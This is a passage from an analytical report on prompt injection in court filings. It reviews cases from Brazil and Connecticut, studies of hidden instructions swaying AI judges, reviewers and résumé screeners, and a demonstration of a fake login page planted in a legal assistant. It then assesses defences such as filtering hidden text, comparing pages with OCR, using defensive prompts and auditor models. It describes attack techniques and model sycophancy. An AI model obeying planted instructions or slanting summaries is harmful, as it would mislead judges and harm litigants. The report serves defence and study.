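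On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office, but Spader did not fine him and let him continue his case. Like the Brazilian judge, Spader held that the attempt itself was wrong, and said this applied to an instruction aimed at any reader's AI tool, including opposing counsel's. Bush and Gray wrote on 2 September that the decision was apparently the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at an American court.

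### What the known cases leave out

Both known attempts were crude. They used white type, which Sagin calls the simplest and best-documented technique, and both contained a blunt command that no reader could mistake for legal argument. Clumsy attempts are more likely to be discovered, so these two cases don't show that people who try this are usually clumsy or that courts usually catch them.

An attempt becomes a reported case only if someone notices the text, recognises it as an instruction to AI and brings it to a judge, who then writes a public decision. Two decisions are very weak evidence of how many attempts went unreported. They would suggest about four attempts in total if courts discover half of them, but about two hundred if courts discover one in a hundred. Neither judgment contains information that helps to choose between these figures.

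The attempts that courts miss probably also differ from those they catch. In Connecticut, reading the motion on paper protected the court by exposing the gaps in the text and keeping the instruction away from any model. A clerk who reads only an AI summary has neither protection, so courts that rely on such summaries are easier to manipulate and, unless the software raises an alert, less likely to discover the attempt.

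A successful attempt might not look like misconduct. If Brook, in the invented roofing case, appealed because the ruling overlooked its limitation defence, the case would be recorded as an ordinary judicial error whether or not the appeal court corrected the mistake. A lawyer who thinks the judge missed a point has little reason to inspect the text layer of the winner's filings.

This does not mean that many attempts have succeeded. Some undiscovered instructions may sit in files that no AI ever read, a possibility that Elliott's own defence described. Others may have reached models that ignored them. A clerk may also have found one and asked the lawyer to file a clean copy, without any public decision. The record is compatible with many harmless attempts, a few successful ones, or both.

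An increase in reported cases would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Techdirt expects many more attempts and compares them with fabricated citations, which went from a novelty to a weekly event. But an opponent can see and check every citation by reading a brief, whereas finding a hidden instruction requires examining the file. The number of discoveries will therefore depend heavily on how many courts and lawyers start checking for them. Publicity about Elliott could encourage both imitators and more checks, and a court that begins to screen every filing might report a sudden rise in cases even if litigants' behaviour has not changed.

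Searching old filings would give a better estimate. The CNJ's Codex, a national store of case data, held about 3.6 billion documents from 144 million cases in 2023, all converted to plain text. An audit of Codex would not find hidden instructions as easily as Sagin argues, because plain text discards the colour and size of words, so a hidden line looks like any other sentence. Investigators could search for sentences that address an AI system, but they would also find petitions complaining about prompt injection and judgments quoting injected prompts, including the Parauapebas ruling. They would have to compare each result with the original file.

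Even a thorough search would reveal only how many attempts litigants had made. To find out whether one had worked, investigators would need to know whether court AI had processed the document and what it had produced. That requires an audit log, a stored record of the documents and instructions the system received and the text it produced. Without one, a court that finds a hidden line in a three-year-old petition cannot tell whether the line influenced the ruling.

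Lee and Wood compare the two court cases with a test of a commercial legal tool. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor put hidden text in a document and gave it to Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex. Vincent's output then covered the chat window with a fake login page that would have sent a user's password to an attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use the platform, so an opponent's document could plausibly have reached it.

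Lee and Wood conclude that the courtroom attempts are by far the least dangerous of the three. That fits the harm these two attempts did, but their harm is a weak basis for judging the danger to courts in general. One instruction reached a court that used no AI on filings, and the other was meant to elicit a weak answer from a defendant who never filed one. Researchers found the vLex flaw by looking for it, using a document they had written and a tool whose output they could watch.

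## How well does manipulation work on current models?

A simple hidden instruction has little effect on most leading models when they grade papers, but it often works on smaller models and, in one large test, on popular chatbots. These results come from outside the courts, and nobody appears to have published a test of prompt injection on a drafting assistant that a court uses. In the closest experiment, language models decided real appeals. It used no hidden text, but the choice of advocate and the order of the arguments often changed who won.

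### Legal decisions without hidden text

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the better advocate wins more often when a language model is the judge. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each appeal had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could defend either answer. The American cases came from a collection that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had used to study how stable models' legal answers are.

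Suttle and Lillis had four models act as advocates and write a total of 1,200 arguments. Models acting as judges then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named the winner. They tested 20 judges, counting a model twice if they ran it at two levels of reasoning. They assigned each advocate to a side at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would have won about half its cases.

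All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates, who won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. The table shows six of the judges. The first column of figures covers the pair of advocates with the widest gap for each judge. For the second, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. For the third, they had each judge decide from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with an argument for the opposite result.

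| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when the order changed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A judge should respond to good arguments, and the models did so to some extent. When Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, the version with access to the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But even the most resistant of the large commercial models ruled for the better advocate about two-thirds of the time, even though that advocate was equally likely to represent either side.

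The stronger advocate won only 63% of the time when GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, was the judge, the lowest rate among the judges. This was probably because the model could not tell which argument was better, not because it was more independent, since changing the order of the arguments reversed more than half of its results.

Some of the changes in the order test may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8% of runs. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree roughly 8 to 15% of the time, so the order may have had no effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% of runs, so its 18% rate of change in the order test is much harder to explain by chance. A clerk who uploads the claimant's brief first could therefore get a different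 recommendation from one who uploads the defendant's first.

The one-sided test resembles a clerk uploading only the motion and asking the model for its view. The large commercial models mostly kept their original answers, while DeepSeek and Qwen usually changed theirs. DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suttle and Lillis expect users of legal decision tools to prefer such models for security reasons, since a court can keep its files on its own machines. A court that chooses a model for confidentiality may therefore get one that a single party can sway more easily.

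Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very differently when the researchers showed it its own first answer and then the opposing argument, as in a chat. It changed its mind in 55% to 66% of trials, depending on the reasoning setting. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which comes from training models to be helpful. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), a study of models that evaluate other models' answers, similarly found that models kept their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question but often changed them when challenged, especially if the challenge claimed authority. A litigant has no access to the judge's chat window, but a clerk who pastes in a party's reply and asks the tool to reconsider could produce the same effect.

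Suttle and Lillis also noticed that models occasionally named a winner that contradicted their own reasoning. A judge who reads only the last line of such an answer would miss the contradiction.

Emotional appeals seem to matter less. According to *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), moving personal stories barely affected models' decisions when a clear rule settled the case, although some immigration cases showed small shifts. A deliberate search for more powerful stories moved the decisions by only 0.6%, which chance could explain. Yet seven of the eight models complied with a single line that reversed the decision rule. A litigant might therefore expect a command to work better than an emotional appeal. But the result does not show that the line would work from inside a party's brief, because a model ought to comply if its user writes that line.

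### Hidden text in documents that AI drafts from

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on industrial work that resembles a drafting assistant's, such as classifying goods for customs, assessing chemical hazards and preparing inspection documents. Text planted in the input documents achieved its purpose in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). That figure is an average across several models, and their individual rates may differ.

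Attempts to falsify the content worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. They are also harder to notice than attempts to extract information, which succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. The CNJ similarly separates manipulation of behaviour from leakage. These results are only loosely comparable to rulings, however, because changing one entry in a standard form is easier than producing several pages of legal reasoning that a judge will find convincing.

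PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a test on a real legal product, Vincent, the legal research assistant that displayed a fake login page. The researchers disguised their hidden text as a quotation from a witness and included code for a web page. When the user asked Vincent to list the direct quotations in the document, it copied the fake one too, and the user's browser ran the code. PromptArmor also found that code in a saved chat could run again whenever someone reopened the chat.

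Vincent did what its user asked, but with text that the user could not see, so a model trained to ignore commands in documents could have made the same mistake. The demonstration did not test whether hidden text could slant Vincent's legal answers. But a drafting assistant that lists the evidence in a case could copy an invisible quotation into its summary in the same way, and the judge would then read testimony that does not appear on the visible page.

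Job applicants already hide false or exaggerated content of this kind. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no explicit instruction. Instead, the applicants had hidden lists of skills or invented experience, hoping that the software would count them.

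Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an account of the same research for the public, describes the 1% as hidden instructions and the trend as accelerating quickly. In the study itself, however, the share of affected résumés rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year. Their number kept growing because applicants submitted more résumés. Zhang and colleagues measured how often people try this, but their figures do not show how often it gets anyone a job.

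The 1% figure is also a poor estimate for court filings. An applicant who is caught may lose one job opportunity, whereas a lawyer risks a fine and a complaint to the bar. But a lawyer may have far more money at stake in a single document.

Visible text also influences hiring software. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding subtle self-promotion to résumés without adding any qualifications. This reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it, but the advantage shrank quickly as more did. The tactic may work better in a close lawsuit than in a job market, because a lawsuit usually has only two sides and often only one will try it.

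### Peer review and grading

Most of the evidence on hidden instructions comes from academic peer review. Researchers review each other's papers for journals and conferences, and some now have a chatbot do it. The author, like a litigant, supplies the document and wants a favourable reading.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 experiments with hidden instructions in papers from two leading AI conferences. They used papers published before November 2022, when chatbots were not yet widely used. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence, and the researchers could reliably steer both the tone of the review and its recommendation.

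*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports a much more reassuring result. The study covered about 40,000 trials in which models marked papers out of ten against fixed criteria. Half of the 144 papers were by students and half by professional researchers. The hidden instruction was to give full marks, written either as one sentence or as a long paragraph that claimed to override all earlier instructions.

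The instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark, across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude was almost unaffected. Gemini was the exception, with scores rising by more than ten points when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of the professional papers. The same instruction at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave nearly 20 points more on average and was most vulnerable to instructions at the end of the paper.

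The two studies disagree partly because Torrielli and colleagues counted how often a chatbot followed an instruction, while Wanjura and colleagues measured how far the average grade moved. The fixed marking criteria may also have left the models less room to inflate a result than a free-form review would. As products, ChatGPT and Gemini can also process an uploaded file in their own way and change the underlying model without the user noticing. The Wharton figures are better evidence about particular models, but the other study comes closer to what happens when a busy person uploads a file to a chatbot.

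The leading models in the Wharton study mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude in 0.1%, even though they often resisted it. A court therefore cannot assume that a filing contains no hidden instructions just because its AI didn't mention any. Several accounts claim that Galileu flagged the line in the Parauapebas petition. Even if it did, an ordinary language model might not do the same without software or instructions designed to look for such text.

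Very high success rates can mean little without a baseline. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025), simple injections achieved acceptance rates of up to 100% in AI reviews of papers from a 2024 conference. But many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without any injection, so an attack could raise their rates by less than five percentage points. The effect is clearer in *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests with long documents. One model produced the result the attacker wanted in 3% of paper reviews without an attack and in 100% with each of six simple attacks.

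The experiment closest to the omitted defence in the roofing example used medical papers. In May 2025, *Invisible Text Injection* tested three commercial models on manuscripts with scientific flaws. Invisible text raised acceptance to nearly 100% and made the models significantly worse at detecting the flaws. A reader of such a review would see a favourable verdict without the information needed to question it.

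The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same weakness to catch reviewers, hiding instructions in papers that would reveal whether a chatbot had written the review. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the conference rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its rules. Some researchers criticised a similar effort at NeurIPS, another AI conference, as a trap that presumes bad faith (The Transmitter, 2026).

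This shows that chatbots in everyday use follow hidden instructions often enough for organisers to rely on it. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the instruction. A model may also be more likely to leave a harmless trace in a review than to change the review's verdict.

### Why one trial proves little

For *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, gave ChatGPT a paper that contained a hidden request for praise. ChatGPT recognised it as one of the papers known to contain such text and called this a significant integrity violation. After a slight change to the wording, ChatGPT became far more enthusiastic about the paper. The first answer probably came more from publicity about the paper than from any ability to detect hidden instructions.

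Running the Connecticut motion through ChatGPT once would be just as uninformative. If a model follows an instruction in three runs out of ten, a single test will miss the problem 70% of the time. A favourable summary would not prove that the instruction worked either, since a model might summarise a one-sided motion favourably anyway. To find out whether the hidden text made a difference, a tester has to run the motion many times with it and many times without it. By now, a chatbot that can search the web may also find news reports about the case, which could make the test fail as in Eindhoven.

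### What changes in a court

The newest models named in these studies date from late 2025 or early 2026, and results for one model are weak evidence about the next. A court also cannot assume that its tool uses a leading model for every step. A supplier might use a cheaper, weaker model to summarise hundreds of pages of the parties' filings, and a stronger, more expensive one to write the draft from that summary, which may already be slanted.

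The way the software prepares a document can matter as much as the model. *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on PDF files containing trivial sums and a line telling them which answer to give. GPT-4o correctly accepted that 1 + 2 = 3, but called it false when the line told it to, whether the type was white or black. When the researchers gave the models screenshots of two of the files instead, none could see the white text. A tool that reads images of pages would therefore probably have missed the lines in the Brazilian and Connecticut filings.

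It is less clear whether a long case file dilutes an instruction. *IntraGuard* argues that hidden text loses its effect more easily in academic manuscripts than in résumés, because manuscripts are longer and more complex. But when Wanjura and colleagues tested two sets of papers, Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable in the set with longer papers. Retrieval also adds chance, because an instruction on page 40 reaches the model only if the software selects that passage.

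A low success rate still leaves a risk when people try repeatedly. If an instruction works one time in twenty, a litigant who uses it in a single filing will probably fail, but a firm that puts it in twenty unrelated filings has about a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming each attempt is independent. A developer's claim that its model resists 95% of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each attacker had and whether they could learn from failure.

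Attackers who can learn what works succeed much more often. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searched for effective wording succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against models acting as evaluators. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites an optimised attack that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. The Wharton study tested only simple instructions, and Wanjura and colleagues warn that more varied attacks could have larger effects.

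A litigant usually cannot test attacks on the court's own tool, but may not need to. Attacks that researchers developed on one open model also worked 50.5% to 62.6% of the time on another, and the survey describes short phrases developed on small models that also raised the scores given by large ones. If a court runs an open-weight model and announces which one, a party can test attacks on an exact copy, though the party would still have to guess the court's prompts and how its software prepares documents.

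The crude wording of the attempts in Parauapebas and Connecticut is little reason to think such attempts will fail. In one set of experiments described in the survey, a direct command worked better than a more complicated technique on all five models tested. Text produced by an automatic search also often reads like nonsense, which would look suspicious to anyone who found it.

The largest remaining gap is that the tests measure outcomes that are easy to count, such as a grade, a recommendation to accept a paper, or the winner of an appeal. A slanted case summary, like the one in the roofing example, is harder to score. Researchers would have to list in advance every argument a fair summary must contain, then compare many summaries of the same file with and without the planted text. A court could do this with its own closed cases, where the judges already know which arguments mattered.

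## Which technical defences help, and where do they fail?

The most useful defences act before the language model reads a filing, when software can still keep hidden text from reaching it. Later defences are weaker because they depend on the model ignoring the hidden text or on somebody noticing what is wrong with the model's summary.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) recommends defences at each of these stages in its technical note of 9 June 2026. The invented roofing case helps show what each would catch. Alder hid a line in white type telling AI systems to leave out Brook's limitation defence, the argument that the claim came too late.

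### Before the model reads the file

Ordinary text extraction keeps the words of a PDF but discards their appearance, so the model receives Alder's white line as normal text. The CNJ recommends that court systems keep each passage's size, colour, contrast with the background and position on the page where technically possible. They should also record its layer and opacity, whether another object covers it, and which filing and page it came from. Simple rules can then detect Alder's line, because white type on a white page has no contrast.

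The software next separates the visible text, which the CNJ calls canonical visible text, from suspect content such as tiny type, hidden layers, comments and unusual metadata. The visible text becomes the main basis for summaries and drafts, and the suspect content stays out of the main input. The assistant would never receive Alder's line, so it would not matter whether the model would have followed it. This protection also still works after a change of model, which is useful because resistance varies so much between models.

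But if Alder printed the same instruction in black type in a caption, the software would correctly class it as visible and pass it on. The rules also need thresholds for size and contrast. Strict thresholds will catch legitimate footnotes and faded stamps, while loose ones will let some hidden text through.

The CNJ warns courts not to discard suspect content silently. The software should keep the passage, note its filing and page, record the technical reason for separating it and let a person review it. Keeping the passage lets the court investigate, though it doesn't protect the draft. The Minas Gerais centre, CIJMG, instead suggests automatic filters that remove hidden text, metadata and suspicious formatting. The original filing would normally remain in the case system, but if the filter keeps no record, nobody will know to examine it.

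The defences at Rondônia's state court include converting documents to plain text to give attackers fewer openings, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *TJRO publica nota técnica sobre risco de manipulação de sistemas de IA* (2025). Conversion can remove active links and embedded code, but it can also keep Alder's words while discarding the colour that would have exposed them. A court should therefore separate the hidden text before converting a document.

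In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested how much worse a detector performs when it sees only the extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a program that looks for prompt injection in text, missed many of the instructions. A detector that also used information about the file's structure did much better, correctly classifying 95.9% of files in a test with equal numbers of manipulated files and innocent lookalikes.

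Neither structure nor wording was reliable alone. Detectors that used only the structure did poorly against the lookalikes. One that used only the words scored perfectly, but further checks showed that it relied on shortcuts in the test data. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their combined detector would work broadly outside the test. Court files are also longer and messier than one-page documents from a generator.

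The CNJ would prefer a separate system to prepare documents before any AI tool uses them. That system can protect only the documents that pass through it, so it offers no protection when a judge uploads a PDF straight to a public chatbot.

Folhapress' *Comitê do CNJ aprova protocolo para barrar manipulação de decisões judiciais* (2026) describes the plan, at an earlier stage, as a human filter that checks documents before AI examines them. People cannot see white type on a white page, so they need software that shows them what the file contains.

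Some Brazilian courts already screen filings. Mato Grosso do Sul's state court built a tool that looks for patterns unusual in legal documents, according to JD1 Notícias' *TJ cria ferramenta após escritório de Campo Grande tentar manipular IA*. At the Supreme Court, the Maria Shield security module found a command hidden in the header of a petition, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). Finding one hidden command doesn't show how much hidden text a tool misses.

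In the Parauapebas case, the white text came to light when the court processed the petition with Galileu, according to the judgment as cited by Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026). This is further evidence that the software flagged the text. Folhapress also reports that Galileu blocked the processing.

### Comparing the page with the text layer

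Rules about text colour and size catch only the hiding methods their designers thought of. Comparing the text layer with an image of the page is more general because it doesn't depend on how someone hid the words. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that makes this comparison.

PhantomLint first searches the text layer for passages similar in meaning to any of ten typical instructions to AI. When it finds one, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear and runs OCR on that image. If words in the text layer are missing from the OCR result, PhantomLint treats them as hidden. On Alder's motion, the image would show nothing between two ordinary sentences, and comparing the OCR result with the text layer would reveal the hidden line.

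The results were very good:

| Documents tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 made for the test, using a range of hiding methods | Found the hidden instruction in all 26 |
| 113 real documents with hidden instructions, mostly CVs and research papers | Found at least part of the instruction in all 113 |
| 6 real documents with visible instructions | Raised no alarms |
| 3,257 papers accepted by a 2025 AI conference | Raised 3 alarms, all false (0.092%) |

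PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents probably overstates how well it would do in practice. Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden instructions, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. An instruction in unusual wording was less likely to enter the sample and is also harder for the tool to find.

The test on conference papers mainly measures PhantomLint's false alarms, because nobody knew how many of the papers contained hidden text. The organisers had reported finding hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Either the authors had removed the instructions before the test or the tool missed them.

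A court would have to adapt the list of phrases, because all ten are in English and several concern peer review or hiring. A Brazilian court would need Portuguese phrases drawn from litigation.

A longer list would not help with hidden text that contains no instruction. Most of the hidden injections in the résumé study were of this kind, as was the fake witness quotation in the Vincent test. A court could compare every passage, not just the suspicious ones, with the page. This should expose an invisible witness quotation, but it would take longer and raise more false alarms.

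PhantomLint took about 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would need more than two years to check a million filings, though a court could spread the work over many machines. The method also relies on OCR detecting roughly the same text that a person can see. OCR can sometimes read print too faint for the human eye, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

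### Why innocent files contain hidden text

Many scanned documents contain invisible text because software makes scans searchable by recognising the words in the picture and storing them in an invisible layer on top. A rule that flags all invisible text would flag these documents and might leave the model with nothing to read. Comparing the layer with the picture solves most of this problem, since the two match unless the software misread a word.

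OCR errors caused all three of PhantomLint's false alarms. In two papers, the OCR failed on non-English letters near wording that resembled an instruction. In the third, the authors had deliberately set some text in very small type, which was harder for the OCR to read. Portuguese often uses letters such as ã and ç, so a Brazilian court could get more false alarms than Murray did unless it used OCR suited to the language.

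Hidden text can also come from templates, because lawyers reuse old documents and leftover text can stay in them for years. Estado de Minas warns that templates downloaded from the internet and drafts by other people can carry a hidden command into a lawyer's own filing. The article also promotes a company's detection tool, but the warning is plausible.

A case from Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, shows how hard it can be to judge a claim that hidden text was accidental. According to Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026), a bank's lawyers found a hidden instruction across the 20 pages of an appeal. The lawyer who had filed it called the text an accidental "technical residue". If the text was on every page, a header or footer in a template could explain the repetition. But the text instructed a chatbot to favour the claimant over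 the bank in any summary. Scanning software does not produce such a sentence by accident, so somebody must have written it, although the lawyer may have copied it unknowingly.

Copying can also make hidden instructions easier to find, because a court that knows the wording can find exact copies with an ordinary text search. In May 2026, a São Paulo judge questioned a lawyer about a hidden passage in a petition filed in 2025. The passage matches an example in CIJMG's note word for word, and Folhapress reports the same wording in cases from the São Paulo and Campinas regions.

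Lawyers can check their own documents too. Brazil's bar association and the legal information company Jusbrasil have launched a free public scanner, which Jornal do Tocantins' *Plataforma de prevenção* describes as the first in the country. It could help a careful lawyer find a command carried over from a template before filing the document.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hidden instructions are rare. Suppose a court system receives 1,000,000 filings, of which 1,000 carry hidden instructions. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean filings would flag 950 filings correctly and 4,995 wrongly. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common hidden instructions are.

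| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 flags, or about 16%, are correct. The detector classifies nearly every clean filing correctly, but there are 999 times as many clean filings as manipulated ones, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If only 100 filings carried hidden instructions, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

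At PhantomLint's measured false-alarm rate of 0.092%, the detector would raise about 920 false alarms instead of 4,995, and about half of all flags would be real. But that rate is based on only three false alarms, so the true rate for conference papers could be as high as about 0.27%. Court filings may also be harder to check than these papers.

The same arithmetic applies to the detector in *CrackedPDFs*. It scored 95.9% on a test in which half the files contained a hidden instruction. In a court where one filing in a thousand contained one, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong.

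At five minutes per flag, checking 5,945 flags would still take only about 500 hours, which is manageable for a court system with a million filings. The greater danger is treating a flag as proof. In this example, a court that accused every flagged lawyer would accuse about five innocent ones for each filing that really contained an instruction. Someone should read the hidden passage before the court contacts anybody.

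The detector would also let through 50 manipulated filings. A clerk who sees that a document has passed a security check may trust its summary more, which would make these 50 filings more dangerous than if the court had no detector.

### Telling the model what to ignore

The CNJ recommends that software wrap case documents in labels that mark them as untrusted data before passing them to the model. A label might state that the claimant wrote the following text and that the model should analyse it without following any commands in it. Labels also help with accuracy in ordinary cases, because the model can attribute a claim to the party who made it instead of presenting it as a fact.

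Labels reduce the risk but cannot enforce the separation, which Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino describe as merely conventional. In the experiments on role confusion, the style of a passage often had more influence than its label.

A defensive prompt is an instruction from the court's user telling the model to ignore and report commands found in case documents. CIJMG recommends one that forbids the model to follow hidden or open commands from the parties. If the model finds a command, it must place a notice before the draft stating who filed the command, where it appears, what it contains and whether the model obeyed it. The statement about obedience is unreliable because a model that followed the command may not report it, and a notice saying the command was ignored does not prove that it was. CIJMG's prompt also has the AI draft the penalty, which creates a separate problem.

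TRF5, a federal appeals court in north-eastern Brazil, developed a much longer version. CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the centre that advises state judges in Acre, adopts and reproduces it. The user pastes its eleven rules into the chat before starting work. Under these rules, the model must take instructions only from the user's direct messages, treat everything in the case file as data, and look for warning signs, including commands addressed to AI, false claims of official authority, invisible characters and suspicious citations.

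The model must rate each sign as low, medium or high. After a high rating, it withholds the draft until the user confirms that they have read the warning. This is sensible because a missing draft is much harder to overlook than a warning above a finished one.

Before delivering any text, the model must also check that it did the task the user requested, that each citation has a traceable source, and that it did not copy a party's words without attribution. It then rereads the answer as an outside auditor would.

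These rules could work well if the model noticed Alder's line, because it would stop and the clerk would learn about it. If the model followed the line without recognising it, the self-check would probably fail too, because the answer would look like the neutral summary the clerk asked for and every sentence in it would have a source.

The protocol states that it can raise false alarms and miss real signs, and that it works only on text the software managed to extract. Because some models follow its rules better than others, it advises users to test it locally before relying on it. It claims that layers of defence materially reduce the remaining risk, but it reports no measurements of its own effect.

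Its safest way of supplying documents is also the most laborious, because the user must paste in each filing separately and mark who wrote it. The least safe is a single PDF that combines several filings, because the model must work out where each one begins. A busy clerk will be tempted to use the single PDF.

Legal language makes the model's task harder because filings are full of commands and requests, such as asking the judge to summon the defendant or rule for the claimant. The model has to distinguish these from instructions to an AI system. A warning system that cannot do so would flag almost every petition. InteliLaw, the company featured in Estado de Minas, designed its detector to recognise the difference.

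A defensive prompt tells the model to ignore commands in the file. The model receives both this instruction and the party's command as text, and may follow either one. The prompt is still worth using because it is easy to add and may be the only defence available to a judge working with a general chatbot. In the Wharton study, leading models rarely mentioned hidden instructions, and an explicit request to report them would probably make the models do so more often. Nobody appears to have measured how much defensive prompts help with court filings, so courts should not treat them as a substitute for filtering the document.

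### Restricting the answer

The CNJ also recommends "response contracts", fixed formats for the model's output. A summary would contain only set fields, such as the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties. Each entry should preferably point to the filing, page or passage that supports it. A tool that sorts cases would have to give its suggested category, its confidence level, the evidence it used and the alternatives.

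Page references make additions easier to catch. If the model copied a witness quotation from invisible text into a summary, software could search the visible text of the cited page and find the quotation missing. A fixed format also leaves less room for an unsupported conclusion, and software can reject an answer that lacks a required field.

The format is much less effective against omissions. In the roofing case, the model could list the cost of repair and the neglected gutters as the disputed points, with a correct page reference for each. The software would accept this list even though it left out the limitation defence. A better format would also list the headings in Brook's answer and require an entry for each. That would catch the omission, provided Brook had given the defence its own heading.

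Output filters check the finished answer against fixed rules outside the model. The CNJ suggests that tools meant only for summarising, sorting or research should not produce text that looks like a ruling. A filter could block phrases such as "I grant" or "I convict", or send the answer to a person for review.

The filter would help against the hidden passage in the São Paulo petition, which asked an AI agent to grant free legal aid and an urgent order. If a summary tool followed that instruction and wrote that it granted them, the filter would catch the phrase. It could also block a legitimate summary that quotes an earlier order in the case, so an alert may work better than automatic blocking.

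The filter cannot do the same for an assistant built to draft rulings, because "I grant" belongs in a ruling. It would not detect Alder's omission either, and the CNJ itself calls output filtering necessary but not sufficient.

The CNJ lists basic output controls among its initial measures and places secure extraction and the separation of suspect text at the next level. That order may suit courts with little money or few technical staff. But a court that stops after the initial measures will have a filter that catches leaked passwords, with very little protection against a slanted summary.

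### Using a second model as a checker

CIJMG proposes an "auditor" AI, a second model that checks the first one's output for manipulation, bias and invented content. Badaró and Puppe (2025), in *'Prompt injection' no Judiciário*, recommend combining an auditor that looks for signs of injection with a "content firewall". The firewall standardises documents, removes metadata and disables active code before the model reads them. Disabling code might have stopped the fake login page in the vLex demonstration. By May 2026, Badaró chaired the CNJ committee that approved the plan for protecting courts.

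A second model can detect problems that fixed rules cannot. It could list the defences in Brook's answer and flag the one missing from the summary. Unlike a search for forbidden phrases, this checks directly whether the summary is slanted.

But the checker is also a language model, so it can fail in the same way. If it reads Alder's motion with the white line still in it, the line may influence both models, because an attack that works on one model often works on another.

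The benefit of adding a second model therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses one manipulated summary in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same summaries, both will still miss one in ten, and the second model will add expense without catching any more.

A court can make the checks more independent by using models from different developers and giving the checker only the visible text. The checker should also list the parties' arguments before it sees the first model's summary, because a fluent summary could influence its reading. When the list and the summary differ, a person should look at the filings. Two summaries often differ even when nobody has manipulated the filings, so this comparison will also produce false alarms.

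### When nothing is hidden

Screening for hidden text does not catch visible persuasion or false content. In the earlier experiments, the added comments and the stronger advocates changed models' decisions without any hidden text. A fabricated case in ordinary type is the same in the text layer as on the page, so comparing the two will not reveal it.

Alder could delete the white line and write in the body of the motion that the claim's timeliness "is undisputed". The filing would then pass every test for hidden text. The assistant might repeat the statement in its summary and correctly cite the page where it appears. Someone would have to read Brook's answer to discover that the statement is false.

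## What errors enter AI-assisted rulings, and how should a draft be checked?

False material has already reached signed rulings in the United States without anyone hiding text in a filing. In two federal cases, it came from an AI tool that someone in the judge's office used. In two Georgia cases, it came through a proposed order from one party's lawyer.

### Two rulings that federal judges withdrew

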